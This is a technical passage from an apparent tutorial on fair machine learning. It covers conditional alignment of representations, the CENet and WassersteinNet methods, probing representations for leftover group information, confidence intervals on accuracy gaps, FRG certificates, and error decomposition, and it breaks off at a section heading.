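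In the spending example, let group 0 be 90% of the population, and let spending be normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of $2,000. Suppose Z is a person's true spending plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of $2,000, regardless of group. This Z is conditionally aligned. Overall average spending is $6,400, and the linear rule with the lowest overall error is

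prediction = 6.4 + 0.576 × (Z − 6.4)

People who actually spend $10,000 get an average prediction of about $8,470. The table compares this rule with four others. Errors are mean squared errors, in thousands of dollars squared.

| Rule | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Accuracy gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 2.08 | 4.37 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| The same rule plus $678 for everyone | 2.76 | 2.76 | 0 | 2.76 |
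| Predict Z itself | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Predict $8,000 for everyone | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Pull each group towards its own average | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

If spending can range from $0 to $20,000, the largest possible squared error is 400, with spending measured in thousands of dollars. The total variation distance between the groups' labels is 0.68, so the repaired bound on the gap is about 273, more than a hundred times the true gap of 2.30. The bound is correct, but a designer who wants to predict the gap should measure how the error varies with the label.

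Adding a constant to every prediction corresponds to moving a common cut-off. Adding b changes a group's error by b² − 2b × (average shortfall), where the shortfall is the label minus the original prediction. If the average shortfalls differ, some value of b makes the errors equal, with or without alignment. But this equality depends on cancellation, so it can disappear if the distribution of spending changes. Predicting Z itself gives an error of 4 at every label and would keep the groups equal after such a change. However, it raises the typical (root mean square) error in group 0 from $1,440 to $2,000 and lowers it in group 1 only from $2,090 to $2,000.

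The constant prediction is useless but equally accurate for both groups. Chi and colleagues prove that this is true of any constant when the groups' labels have the same average and the same average square. The averages differ here, but the midpoint between them is still equally accurate for both groups because the spreads are equal.

The last rule is the best for both groups, but it needs each person's group at prediction time. It also violates conditional alignment, because people with the same spending get different average predictions depending on their group.

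### CENet

Chi and colleagues propose two training methods. The first, CENet, is adversarial training with mean squared error as the prediction loss. The adversary, which they call a discriminator, receives both Z and the true label, and its cross-entropy loss is weighted by λ.

Their analysis starts with the best discriminator for a fixed encoder. Suppose that, among people with a certain Z and label, a share s belongs to group 1. If the discriminator answers f, its average loss on them is −s × ln f − (1 − s) × ln(1 − f), which is lowest at f = s. The loss that remains is the entropy of the group given Z and Y, written H(A | Z, Y). This is the uncertainty about a person's group that is left when Z and Y are known, and it satisfies

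H(A | Z, Y) = H(A | Y) − I(A; Z | Y)

H(A | Y) depends only on the data, so the encoder can't change it. By maximising the discriminator's loss, the encoder therefore minimises I(A; Z | Y), the information that Z carries about the group once the label is known. This information is zero exactly when Z is conditionally aligned.

As with other adversarial methods, the result holds only if the discriminator reaches its optimum. CENet's penalty does not by itself discourage Z from containing information about the label, because I(A; Z | Y) is also zero when Z equals Y.

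### WassersteinNet

The second method, WassersteinNet, replaces the cross-entropy with the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of Z and Y. The distance a person is moved from one point to another is the change in Z plus the change in Y. A second network estimates the Wasserstein distance, and its weights are kept within a small range so that its output can't change too quickly as its input changes.

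Chi and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.4 that an encoder that minimises this distance is conditionally aligned. They prove correctly that the joint distance can't be smaller than the distance between the labels alone, since every move is at least as long as the change in Y. They then assume that the joint distance reaches this lower bound when the conditional distributions agree, which is true if the groups have the same distribution of labels, but not in general.

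At the invented bank, 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay. Making one group's labels match the other's requires changing the labels of a fraction δ = 0.20 of that group. If Z equals Y, each of these people must move by 1 in both Y and Z, so the joint distance is 2δ = 0.40. If Z is the same for everyone, they move only in Y, and the distance is δ = 0.20. Both representations are exactly aligned, but the penalty is twice as large for the informative one.

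A third encoder disproves the theorem. Let Z be 1 for the half of each group most likely to repay and 0 for the rest, and suppose that the ranking is perfect. In group 0, everyone with Z = 1 repays. In group 1, 30 of every 50 do. The groups' joint distributions differ only for a fifth of people, who have Z = 1 in both groups but repay in group 0 and default in group 1. Changing the labels of that fifth makes the distributions match, so the distance between them is 0.20, the smallest possible. Yet no defaulters in group 0 have Z = 1, while 20 of every 70 defaulters in group 1 do, so Z is not conditionally aligned.

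| Encoder | Joint distance | Conditionally aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Z equals the true label | 0.40 | Yes |
| Z is the same for everyone | 0.20 | Yes |
| Z marks the top half of each group | 0.20 | No |

The distance reaches its minimum only if the people who change label keep their Z, which means Z has the same distribution in both groups. When the labels differ, a strong WassersteinNet penalty therefore pushes the model towards marginal alignment and the errors that marginal alignment makes unavoidable.

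The encoder can reduce this pressure by making Z smaller. If Z is Y / 100, the joint distance is only 1.01δ, and the predictor can multiply Z by 100 to recover the label. But shrinking Z also weakens the penalty on conditional misalignment. A cleaner remedy is to weight the records so that both groups have the same label distribution before calculating the distance. The minimum distance is then zero, and only a conditionally aligned Z reaches it.

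Zhao proves that if a predictor's output changes at most ρ times as fast as its input, the groups' mean absolute errors differ by at most √(ρ² + 1) times the Wasserstein distance between their joint distributions of input and label. The bound doesn't require the conditional distributions to be aligned, and it also applies to a predictor whose input is the representation Z. However, the Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the groups' average labels, so the bound can't be smaller than that difference.

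### The experiments of Chi and colleagues

They tested both methods on five datasets, two of which have yes-or-no labels that they treated as the numbers 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Records | Predicted quantity | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 (0 or 1) | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years (0 or 1) | White and non-white defendants |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Communities at least 80% white, and others |
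| Law School | 1,823 | Undergraduate grade average | Men and women |
| Medical Insurance Cost | 364 | Yearly medical charges | 33 men and 331 women |

Each result is an average over ten random seeds. The measure of usefulness is R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average. The two baselines were bounded group loss, which keeps every group's error below a chosen limit, and the coefficient-of-determination method (CoD), which limits how strongly the predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. CoD needed too much memory to run on the Adult dataset.

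Chi and colleagues report that their two methods, WassersteinNet and CENet, reduced the gap more than the baselines on every dataset and had the best trade-off between gap and R² on all but Law School. WassersteinNet was more reliable. As its λ rose, the gap and R² both tended to fall. CENet sometimes failed to shrink the gap on Adult, Crime and Insurance, and it lost considerable predictive power on Adult and Crime. Chi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training with an imperfect discriminator. Higher values of λ also made the results vary more between seeds.

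The reductions on Adult were modest. With a limit too loose to matter, bounded group loss had a gap of 0.073 and an R² of 0.37, which corresponds to mean squared errors of about 0.14 for men and 0.07 for women. The gaps plotted for Adult on the poster by Chi and colleagues run from about 0.055 to 0.080, so even the best setting left roughly three-quarters of the 0.073 gap. Neither method balances the errors for high and low earners. The base-rate gap in these records is 0.199, so if Z was exactly aligned, a remaining gap of 0.055 means that the mean squared error was about 0.28 higher for high earners than for low earners.

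On Law School, both methods reduced the gap only with a heavy loss of predictive power. Predictive power was already low, as bounded group loss had an R² of only 0.14. Chi and colleagues suspect that the features are noisier for one group. Another possible explanation is that the penalty pushed the predictions towards a constant, which gives a small gap whenever men's and women's grades have similar averages and spreads.

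Two of the comparisons are weak. The Insurance data are simulated, and the researchers kept only 5% of the men and 50% of the women to create an imbalance. With 30% of the records held out for testing, the men's error is measured on about ten people. The published CoD results on Law School are almost identical to those on Crime, including an R² of 0.3284 and a gap of 0.0307 at the same setting, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

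The experiments also don't measure how well either method aligned Z, so WassersteinNet's smaller gaps could come from conditional alignment, partial marginal alignment or less informative predictions. In theory CENet has the better objective for conditional alignment, so its weaker results reflect the difficulty of training against a discriminator.

Zhao ran a related test on Law School data with a Wasserstein penalty on the marginal distributions of Z, averaging over five runs. At the highest penalty weight, the gap between the groups' errors fell from 0.011 to 0.006, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. This looks like a much smaller loss of accuracy than Chi and colleagues found, but Zhao doesn't report R². An overall error of 0.034 may be little better than a constant prediction would give, in which case the model had little accuracy to lose.

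### Later work on equal error

Some later methods impose equal errors directly, without aligning anything. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, look for the model with the lowest overall error among those whose group errors differ by at most a chosen tolerance. Standard solvers can't handle this constraint, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. For a tolerance of zero, their algorithm solves a series of easier problems instead:

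1. Choose a trial error level.
2. Among models whose error for group 0 is at most that level, find the one with the lowest error for group 1.
3. If group 1's error is above the level, raise the level. Otherwise, lower it.
4. Repeat, halving the search interval each time, until the two errors meet.

They prove that the algorithm finds the best model with equal errors if the loss is strictly convex and each group's own best model fits that group at least as well as it fits the other. Linear regression satisfies the first condition. Deep networks don't, so they train the network normally, freeze every layer except the last, and apply the algorithm to that layer. A designer could do the same on top of an aligned Z.

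Khalili and colleagues tested the algorithm by predicting law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam scores and earlier grades, using data on 18,285 white and 1,282 Black students. The table gives test results for a tolerance of zero, averaged over five random splits.

| Method | Overall mean squared error | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the difference in error | 0.925 | 0.162 |
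| Linear approximation of the constraint | 0.909 | 0.269 |
| FairBatch (draws more records from the worse-served group) | 0.812 | 0.286 |
| Their algorithm | 0.919 | 0.070 |
| A faster, approximate version | 0.952 | 0.093 |

Their algorithm had the smallest gap, but it was still 0.070 on new students (standard deviation 0.047), because errors that are equal in the training data need not be equal in other data. With a tolerance of 0.1, the overall error was 0.856 and the gap was 0.135. Halving that gap raised the overall error by 0.063.

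Requiring equal accuracy can make predictions worse for the better-served group without improving them for the other group. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024) derives a formula for the best predictor with equal mean squared errors when the predictor may use the group as an input. In the solution, one group can keep its unconstrained predictor. If a predictor that uses the group is already the best possible for each group, the worse-served group's error can't go any lower, so equality requires raising the other group's error. This is called levelling down. A constraint on the predictor can't help the worse-served group, though better features or more data could.

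Later papers also study conditional alignment for numerical labels. *FairReweighing* (2025) weights the training records using estimated densities, so it doesn't need people with identical labels. It also handles numerical sensitive attributes, such as age, but its guarantee covers only the training data and assumes conditional independence. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses information theory to study how useful predictions can be if they are independent of the group given the true outcome. Neither paper's criterion ensures equal mean squared error across groups, since the error can still vary with the label.

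Equal error is one of several goals in fair regression. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) measures unfairness by the difference between the groups' errors, as Chi and colleagues do. Other recent work constrains the distribution of predictions instead. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that full demographic parity is often too restrictive for numerical predictions, and require it only at chosen thresholds or quantiles. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) allows a limited departure from parity. In one simulation, setting the tolerance at half the original parity gap removed almost half of that gap and raised mean squared error by about a quarter as much as full parity did. These methods don't constrain the accuracy gap, so they may narrow or widen it.

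Equal mean squared error can also hide differences that matter. If a model overestimates everyone's spending by $2,000 in one group and underestimates it by $2,000 in the other, the mean squared errors are equal, but a budget based on the predictions would leave the second group short of money. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) therefore test whether the whole distribution of prediction errors is similar across groups. They then use permutation tests to find which groups the model treats differently and how. These tests compare the observed difference in a statistic with the differences that arise when group labels are shuffled at random.

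## Checking that the alignment and the equal accuracy are real

Good training results don't prove that Z is aligned, because a weak adversary or a noisy distance estimate can miss group information that remains in Z. A small accuracy gap on one test set can also be due to chance. With records held back from training, a designer can probe Z for group information, work out how large an accuracy gap that information allows, and measure the actual gap. If other people will build predictors on Z, the designer also has to test Z on their labels or certify it.

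### Probing the frozen representation

A probe is a model that tries to predict the group from Z after the encoder has stopped changing. For conditional alignment, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the encoder and run it on records that neither it nor its adversary trained on.
2. Separate these records by true label, and split each part into training and test records.
3. For each label, train several kinds of model to predict the group from Z.
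4. Choose the best one using some of the training records, and score it on the test records.

Parikh and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree and three neural networks as probes. At least one probe should be stronger than the training adversary. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, recovered far more information about sensitive attributes from adversarially trained representations than an earlier paper had. They attribute the difference to the earlier paper's probe, a logistic regression that was weaker than the adversary the encoder had been trained against.

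Probing for group membership across the whole population can miss differences between groups that matter for equalized odds. For the bank encoder that marks the half of each group most likely to repay, no probe can predict group better than chance overall, but among defaulters a probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 64%.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The label was a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.89. After the researchers applied LEACE, a formula that gives both groups the same average Z, a probe that used only Z did worse than the diagnosis alone, which an auditor could count as a pass. But probes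 that compared patients with the same diagnosis could still detect the tube. Only about a fifth of the image pairs used to compute the overall AUROC share a diagnosis, so it hardly reflects what happens within a label.

Averaging the probe's score over labels can also hide a problem in one label, so the designer should report the score for each label separately. Scoring a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE gives no evidence of alignment, because the formula forces the probe's AUROC to 0.5 on those records.

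A successful probe proves that group information remains in Z. Like an adversary's, its balanced accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance, apart from sampling error. The probe's answers are also yes-or-no predictions based on Z, so at least one predictor has an equalized-odds gap at least that large. A failed probe shows only that one model, trained on a limited number of records, found no usable pattern. The true distance could still be anything up to 1.

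### How much information survives

In the largest test of this kind, *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) trained eight methods on six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each combination, they made 15 random splits into training and test data and tried 100 settings on each split with three-fold cross-validation. They then retrained each method with its best setting at 11 strengths of the fairness penalty, from 0 to 1, and extracted Z from the second-to-last layer. Finally, an automated machine learning system searched for the model that best predicted the sensitive attribute from Z.

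This took about 225,000 model fits. Going by the experimental design, 216,000 of these went into the search for settings. Probing about 7,900 encoders, with roughly 14 candidate models for each, took another 110,000 automated-learning fits.

The probes performed at about chance at high penalty strengths when the encoder added random noise to Z or quantized it (rounded it to a few possible values). With deterministic, unquantized encoders, they stayed well above chance at many or all strengths. Methods with such encoders included adversarial training with a gradient reversal layer, an MMD penalty, a normalizing flow and the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. On COMPAS, the adversarial method's decisions had a small demographic parity gap, but its Z still revealed ethnicity.

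Cerrato and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, Z contains exactly as much information about the group as X does. They assume that layers with activation functions such as tanh meet this condition even when they have fewer outputs than inputs, which is not true in general. For example, a layer that adds two features gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same output, and an encoder that gives everyone the same Z is deterministic but removes all the information. On a finite dataset, though, a layer with ordinary decimal weights almost never gives two different records exactly the same output, so the conclusion usually holds in practice.

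Suppose an encoder outputs scores that are multiples of 0.1 and have the same distribution for men and women, but then adds 0.001 to each woman's score. A smooth adversary would barely detect the difference, while a decision tree could determine everyone's sex from the third decimal place. Rounding to one decimal place would remove this information completely. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce the total variation distance between the two groups' score distributions from 1 to at most 0.004.

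Noise protects Z only if each person's record is released only once. If someone could average 10,000 noisy copies of the same record, the distance in this example would return to as much as 0.38. In a similar test in *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise inside image classifiers, averaging noisy copies made the sensitive information easier to recover.

The experiment by Cerrato and colleagues gives only limited evidence about conditional alignment. They tested methods that aim at marginal alignment, and they ran their probes on the whole population, not within each label. They also chose settings that predicted the label well with the fairness penalty switched off, so some deterministic methods might have removed more group information with settings chosen for that purpose. But the reason deterministic methods failed applies to both kinds of alignment, because a deterministic encoder that keeps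 every record distinct also keeps records distinct within each label.

Song and Shmatikov had already reported in 2019 that stronger "censoring", their word for removing an attribute from Z, did not help. They gave the probe the same architecture as the training adversary, two layers with 256 and 128 units. They also built a stronger attack, which trains a separate model to predict the sensitive attribute from the original inputs, learns to convert the censored Z into that model's internal features, and predicts the attribute from those. The table shows each attack's accuracy in percent.

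| Data | Sensitive attribute | Guessing the commonest value | Uncensored Z | After adversarial training | With the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Places | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Tweets | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
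| Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |

On the FaceScrub photographs, the stronger attack recovered more from the censored Z than the ordinary probe had from the uncensored Z. The attack's only information about a person is Z, so the ordinary probe must have missed information that was there.

On FaceScrub and the tweets, raising the adversary's weight damaged the main task, while the attack lost little or no accuracy. On UTKFace and the Yelp reviews, a higher weight made the attack more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary's term may have overpowered the rest of the training. These experiments were about privacy, and several of the attributes have hundreds of values, so hiding them is harder than hiding which of two groups a person belongs to.

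*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that nonlinear probes can still recover an attribute after existing methods try to erase it from finished representations. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, even a logistic regression recovered considerable information about the attribute after adversarial training. *FairNVT* reports more encouraging results. Probes with three and ten hidden layers recovered more than the basic probe did, but the attribute was still much harder to predict than before the method was applied.

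### What the leftover information allows

The designer can turn the probe results into a limit on the accuracy gap. Let d0 be the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z among people with negative labels, and d1 the distance among people with positive labels. The exact split of the accuracy gap gives, for any predictor built on Z,

accuracy gap ≤ (1 − p0) × d0 + p0 × d1 + base-rate gap × |FNR1 − FPR1|

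where p0 is group 0's base rate and the last term uses group 1's error rates.

Suppose the best probe on Adult has a balanced accuracy of 52% among low earners and 56% among high earners. The distances are then at least 0.04 and 0.12. If they equal these minimums, and men are group 0, the first two terms add up to 0.690 × 0.04 + 0.310 × 0.12 = 0.065. If a predictor has equal FPR and FNR for women, the base-rate term is zero, so the accuracy gap is at most 0.065. If it has the cautious model's rates for women (FPR 0.06 and FNR 0.45), the base-rate term is 0.077, so the gap is between 0.012 and 0.142.

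This limit is reliable only if the probe is close to the best possible. If a better probe reached 65% accuracy among high earners, d1 would be at least 0.30, and the limit would rise from 0.065 to 0.121.

Many papers report a probe's AUROC instead of its balanced accuracy. If the probe is the best possible one, the distance d satisfies

1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)) ≤ d ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

After conditional alignment, Parikh and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.59 for edema, and this value corresponds to a distance between 0.09 and 0.18. Error rates can therefore differ a lot between groups even when a probe's AUROC is close to chance.

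### Measuring the gap with an interval

The limit covers every predictor that anyone could build on Z, and most predictors will have a smaller gap. For a particular predictor, the designer should measure the gap on labelled test records and give a margin of error. If a group has n test records and an error rate Err, the measured error rate has a variance of Err × (1 − Err) / n. The variances of the two groups add, so the 95% margin on the gap is

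1.96 × √( Err0 × (1 − Err0) / n0 + Err1 × (1 − Err1) / n1 )

Adult's usual test set has 15,060 records, about 10,135 men and 4,925 women. With the error rates of Zhao and Gordon's uncorrected network, the margin is

1.96 × √( 0.195 × 0.805 / 10,135 + 0.080 × 0.920 / 4,925 ) = 0.011

The COMPAS test set that Zhao and colleagues used has 1,852 records, about 952 black defendants and 900 others. With an error rate of 0.33 in both groups, the margin is

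1.96 × √( 0.33 × 0.67 / 952 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 900 ) = 0.043

On COMPAS, an accuracy gap between groups of less than four percentage points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 17,000 test records in each group.

We can conclude that a gap is small only if its whole interval lies within the tolerance the designer has chosen. Failing to find a gap is not enough. Suppose the tolerance is 0.03. On Adult, a measured gap of 0.015 has an interval from 0.004 to 0.026, so the gap is probably not zero but is acceptably small. On COMPAS, a measured gap of zero has an interval from −0.043 to 0.043, so the true gap could still be larger than the tolerance.

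Papers usually report the accuracy gap as an absolute value, which makes small gaps look larger. Even if a model were equally accurate for both groups, its measured gap on the COMPAS test set would average 0.017. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this overestimate when every run uses the same test records. Reporting which group has the higher error, and averaging the signed differences, at least shows whether the gap has the same direction across runs.

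The formula covers only the variation from which people happen to be in the test set, not the variation from retraining with a different random seed. When the designer compares two models on the same test records, many of their errors fall on the same people, so the formula for independent samples usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their gaps. A paired bootstrap accounts for this overlap by resampling the test records with replacement and recalculating both models' gaps on each resample. Parikh and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for tabular data and 2,000 for X-rays.

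The bootstrap also works for mean squared error, where a few very large errors can dominate a group's average. But it can't make up for too little data. Chi and colleagues' insurance experiment had about ten men in the test set, too few for any calculation to give a useful interval.

The designer should also measure the differences in FPR and FNR between groups, because these can cancel and leave no accuracy gap, as at the invented bank. They are harder to measure precisely than the accuracy gap. Adult's test set has only about 560 high-earning women, so if the FNR is 0.45 for both sexes, the margin of error on the difference in FNR is 0.045, four times the margin on the accuracy gap.

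If the designer tries many penalty weights and reports the one with the smallest gap on the test set, the reported gap will tend to be too small. The designer can avoid this by choosing the weight on validation data and using the test set only once.

### Using the representation for another label

Conditional alignment guarantees equalized odds only for the label used in the alignment, so predictions of another label can have very unequal errors.

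The bank's conditionally aligned encoder gives the code "strong" to 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Suppose the marketing team uses the code to predict who will move house within a year, and that half of each group will. Most of the people who will move would repay in group 0, but most would default in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Will move | 50 | 50 |
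| – of whom would repay | 40 | 10 |
| – of whom have the code "strong" | 33 | 12 |
| Will stay | 50 | 50 |
| – of whom would repay | 10 | 20 |
| – of whom have the code "strong" | 12 | 19 |
| Errors if "strong" predicts moving | 29 | 57 |

Across both groups, 45 of the 76 people with the code "strong" will move, compared with 55 of the 124 with the code "weak", so an ordinary classifier would predict that only the "strong" people will move. It would miss 34% of the movers in group 0 and 76% of those in group 1. The accuracy gap is 28 percentage points, even though the groups have equal base rates for moving and Z is exactly aligned for repayment.

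Aligning Z for both labels usually isn't possible either. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that, except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow accurate predictions for both. In the bank example, 40 of the 50 people in group 0 who would repay will move, compared with 10 of the 30 in group 1. If Z revealed who will move, it would therefore also carry information about group among people who would repay, and would no longer be aligned for repayment.

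TransFair, a benchmark by Pouget and colleagues, tests how much this matters in practice on two datasets. One covers 183,896 working Californians from a census survey, with sex as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the training label. The other contains 218,415 hospital records, with age over 60 as the sensitive attribute and a non-zero Charlson index as the training label.

Each dataset has four other labels that the encoder never trains on. Pouget and colleagues chose them to vary in how often they agree with the training label, from 86.3% of records to 54.5% in the census data and from 70.3% to 50.0% in the hospital data. They kept a label only if an ordinary classifier was clearly more accurate than always giving the more common answer, and if the classifier's predictions had a demographic parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5.

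The researchers trained five methods on the original label, then trained a small neural network on Z for every label. Performance on unrelated labels dropped most sharply on the hospital data. When they trained one of the methods, FARE, directly on each new label, it reached a reasonable trade-off every time, so the new labels weren't too hard in themselves.

They also trained three methods to reconstruct the original features instead of predicting the training label. This clearly helped FARE on weakly related labels but hurt it on closely related ones. The other two methods improved only slightly on some labels.

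Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement between two labels as a sign that the labels are independent. This is exact only if at least one of the labels splits the population in half. For example, two independent labels that each put 70% of people in their more common class can agree on 58% of people. The benchmark's ordering of labels by relatedness is therefore approximate.

TransFair measures demographic parity, not equalized odds or the accuracy gap, so it shows that fairness can fail to carry over but not how badly it would fail with a conditionally aligned Z. The best direct evidence still comes from the ten insurance-claim labels in Madras and colleagues' work, where the gap in error rates shrank on average but remained large for some conditions. A company that wants equal error rates therefore has to repeat the within-label probes and the gap measurement for each new label, which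 requires records with both that label and the group.

### Certificates

All of these checks describe the test records. A certificate is a statement about future people, such as "with 90% confidence, no predictor built on this encoder will have a demographic parity gap above 0.08". Luo and colleagues let the user choose both numbers. Their method, FRG, works as follows:

1. Split the data into a large part and a small part.
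2. Train an encoder on the large part, under a constraint that makes it likely to pass the later test.
3. Train a new adversary on the large part to predict the group from the encoder's Z.
4. On the small part, pair people from the two groups, and calculate how much more often the adversary answers "group 1" for one group than for the other, with a confidence interval.
5. Return the encoder if the whole interval is within the chosen limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

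Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the adversary answers "man" for 52% of men and 49% of women. The difference is 0.03, and its 90% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.067. The encoder passes if the limit is 0.08 and fails if it is 0.04. After a failure, FRG doesn't test another encoder on the same records, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

The 90% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but Luo and colleagues train an ordinary model and assume it is close to the best. As with a failed probe, a weak adversary may miss differences that exist. For example, an adversary that always predicts the larger group gives a difference of exactly zero, so any encoder would pass. The designer should therefore train the adversary with equal weight on the two groups and try several kinds of adversary.

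Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, Californian income data and hospital records, with 20 training sets for each setting and a permitted failure rate of 10%. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Several older methods met the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data. CFAIR was one of them, which is unsurprising because conditional alignment doesn't aim at demographic parity. Twenty runs are few for checking a 10% failure rate, since a method that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

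Two other certificates don't need a strong adversary. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes an earlier version of FRG that puts a confidence bound on the mutual information between Z and the group, which limits the gap of every predictor. The 2025 paper rejects this approach because the bounds are usually too loose to leave Z useful. FARE uses a decision tree as its encoder, so Z can take only as many values as the tree has leaves. The designer can estimate the distance between the groups by counting how many people from each group reach each leaf. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, FARE also kept within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the user's limit.

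FRG extends to equalized odds if the true labels are available. The designer runs the test separately on people with negative labels and people with positive labels, and allows each test half of the permitted failure rate. The certificate then covers every predictor built on Z, but only for the label used in the tests.

How small a limit the test can certify depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label. Luo and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for the test, which on Adult is about 2,700 records, including about 100 high-earning women. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin is about 0.14 if the adversary predicts "man" for about half of each group, so the test could not certify a limit below that.

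A certificate on the accuracy gap needs more than this. No encoder can guarantee a small accuracy gap for every predictor, because someone can always build one that answers "no" to everyone, and its gap equals the base-rate gap. The certificate has to include a condition on the predictor. If ε is the certified limit on the equalized-odds gap, then

accuracy gap ≤ ε + base-rate gap × |FNR − FPR|

where FNR and FPR are the rates for both groups pooled. With ε = 0.05 and Adult's base rates, a predictor whose pooled rates differ by 0.10 has an accuracy gap of at most 0.07.

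This suggests that the team that builds the encoder could certify ε and publish the base-rate gap, while each team that builds a predictor measures its own pooled FPR and FNR. The predictor teams need true labels but don't need to know anyone's sex or race. All of these quantities are estimates, so the permitted failure rate has to be divided among the two equalized-odds tests, the base-rate gap and the pooled rates. None of the work described here has built or tested such a certificate.

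FRG also assumes that future records come from the same distribution as the data used for the certificate. If only the base rates change, only the base-rate gap would need updating, but after other changes the encoder would need retesting.

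## Deciding between alignment and other routes to equal accuracy

A model can be less accurate for one group for several reasons, and alignment suits only some of them. A designer should find out why the gap exists before choosing a method.

### Finding the source of the gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into noise, bias and variance in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* The split uses a thought experiment in which the same algorithm is trained on many random samples and the resulting models vote on each person.

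- Noise, as in Zhao and Gordon's theorem, is the error of the best possible rule on the available features.
- Bias is the error that arises when the majority vote departs from that best rule, for example because a linear model can't fit a curved relationship.
- Variance is the error that arises when a single model departs from the majority vote because of the sample it happened to learn from.

The accuracy gap is the sum of the groups' differences in bias, variance and noise. More records reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Only new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues show that if the noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either new features or more bias or variance for some group.

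When one group's data are less informative, alignment closes the accuracy gap by making predictions worse for the other group. Suppose a bank has ten years of payment history for group 0 and one year for group 1. The best rule has an FPR and an FNR of 0.10 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1. Conditional alignment gives both groups the same error rates, but no encoder can add information to group 1's single year of history. The encoder can therefore only discard information from group 0's history until that group's error rates rise to about 0.25, which helps nobody in group 1. Buying longer histories for group 1 would instead narrow the gap by lowering group 1's error rates.

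To tell these cases apart, the designer can train on growing samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

error after n records = δ + α × n^(−β)

The first term, δ, is the noise plus any bias that more data can't remove, and the second term shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. If the accuracy gap between groups shrinks as n grows, more records will help. If the groups' errors level off at different values of δ, the designer needs new features or a different kind of model.

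On Adult, Chen and colleagues found that training a random forest on 10,000 records instead of 1,000 reduced the difference in FNR between men and women by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data the groups would still differ by 0.04 in FNR and 0.08 in FPR. Their model's differences were 0.060 and 0.078, so more records of the same kind would hardly change the FPR difference. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the noise was between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Noise alone could therefore produce an accuracy gap of 0.03 to 0.15, a range that includes the 0.115 gap in Zhao and Gordon's network.

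These noise estimates are rough. No estimator is guaranteed to converge without assumptions about the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also warns that researchers often can't estimate noise directly because they don't know the best possible rule.

Looking at subgroups can show which features to collect. Among executives and managers in the Adult dataset, the random forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. The gap was wider among managers, so a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help. In a second test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates, so base rates don't explain that gap. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 0.12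 to 0.30 across five ethnic groups.

Collecting more data looked most promising for predicting book ratings from reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the fitted curves suggested that sampling more of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap. That is an extrapolation, and nobody collected the extra reviews.

### The argument that alignment is futile

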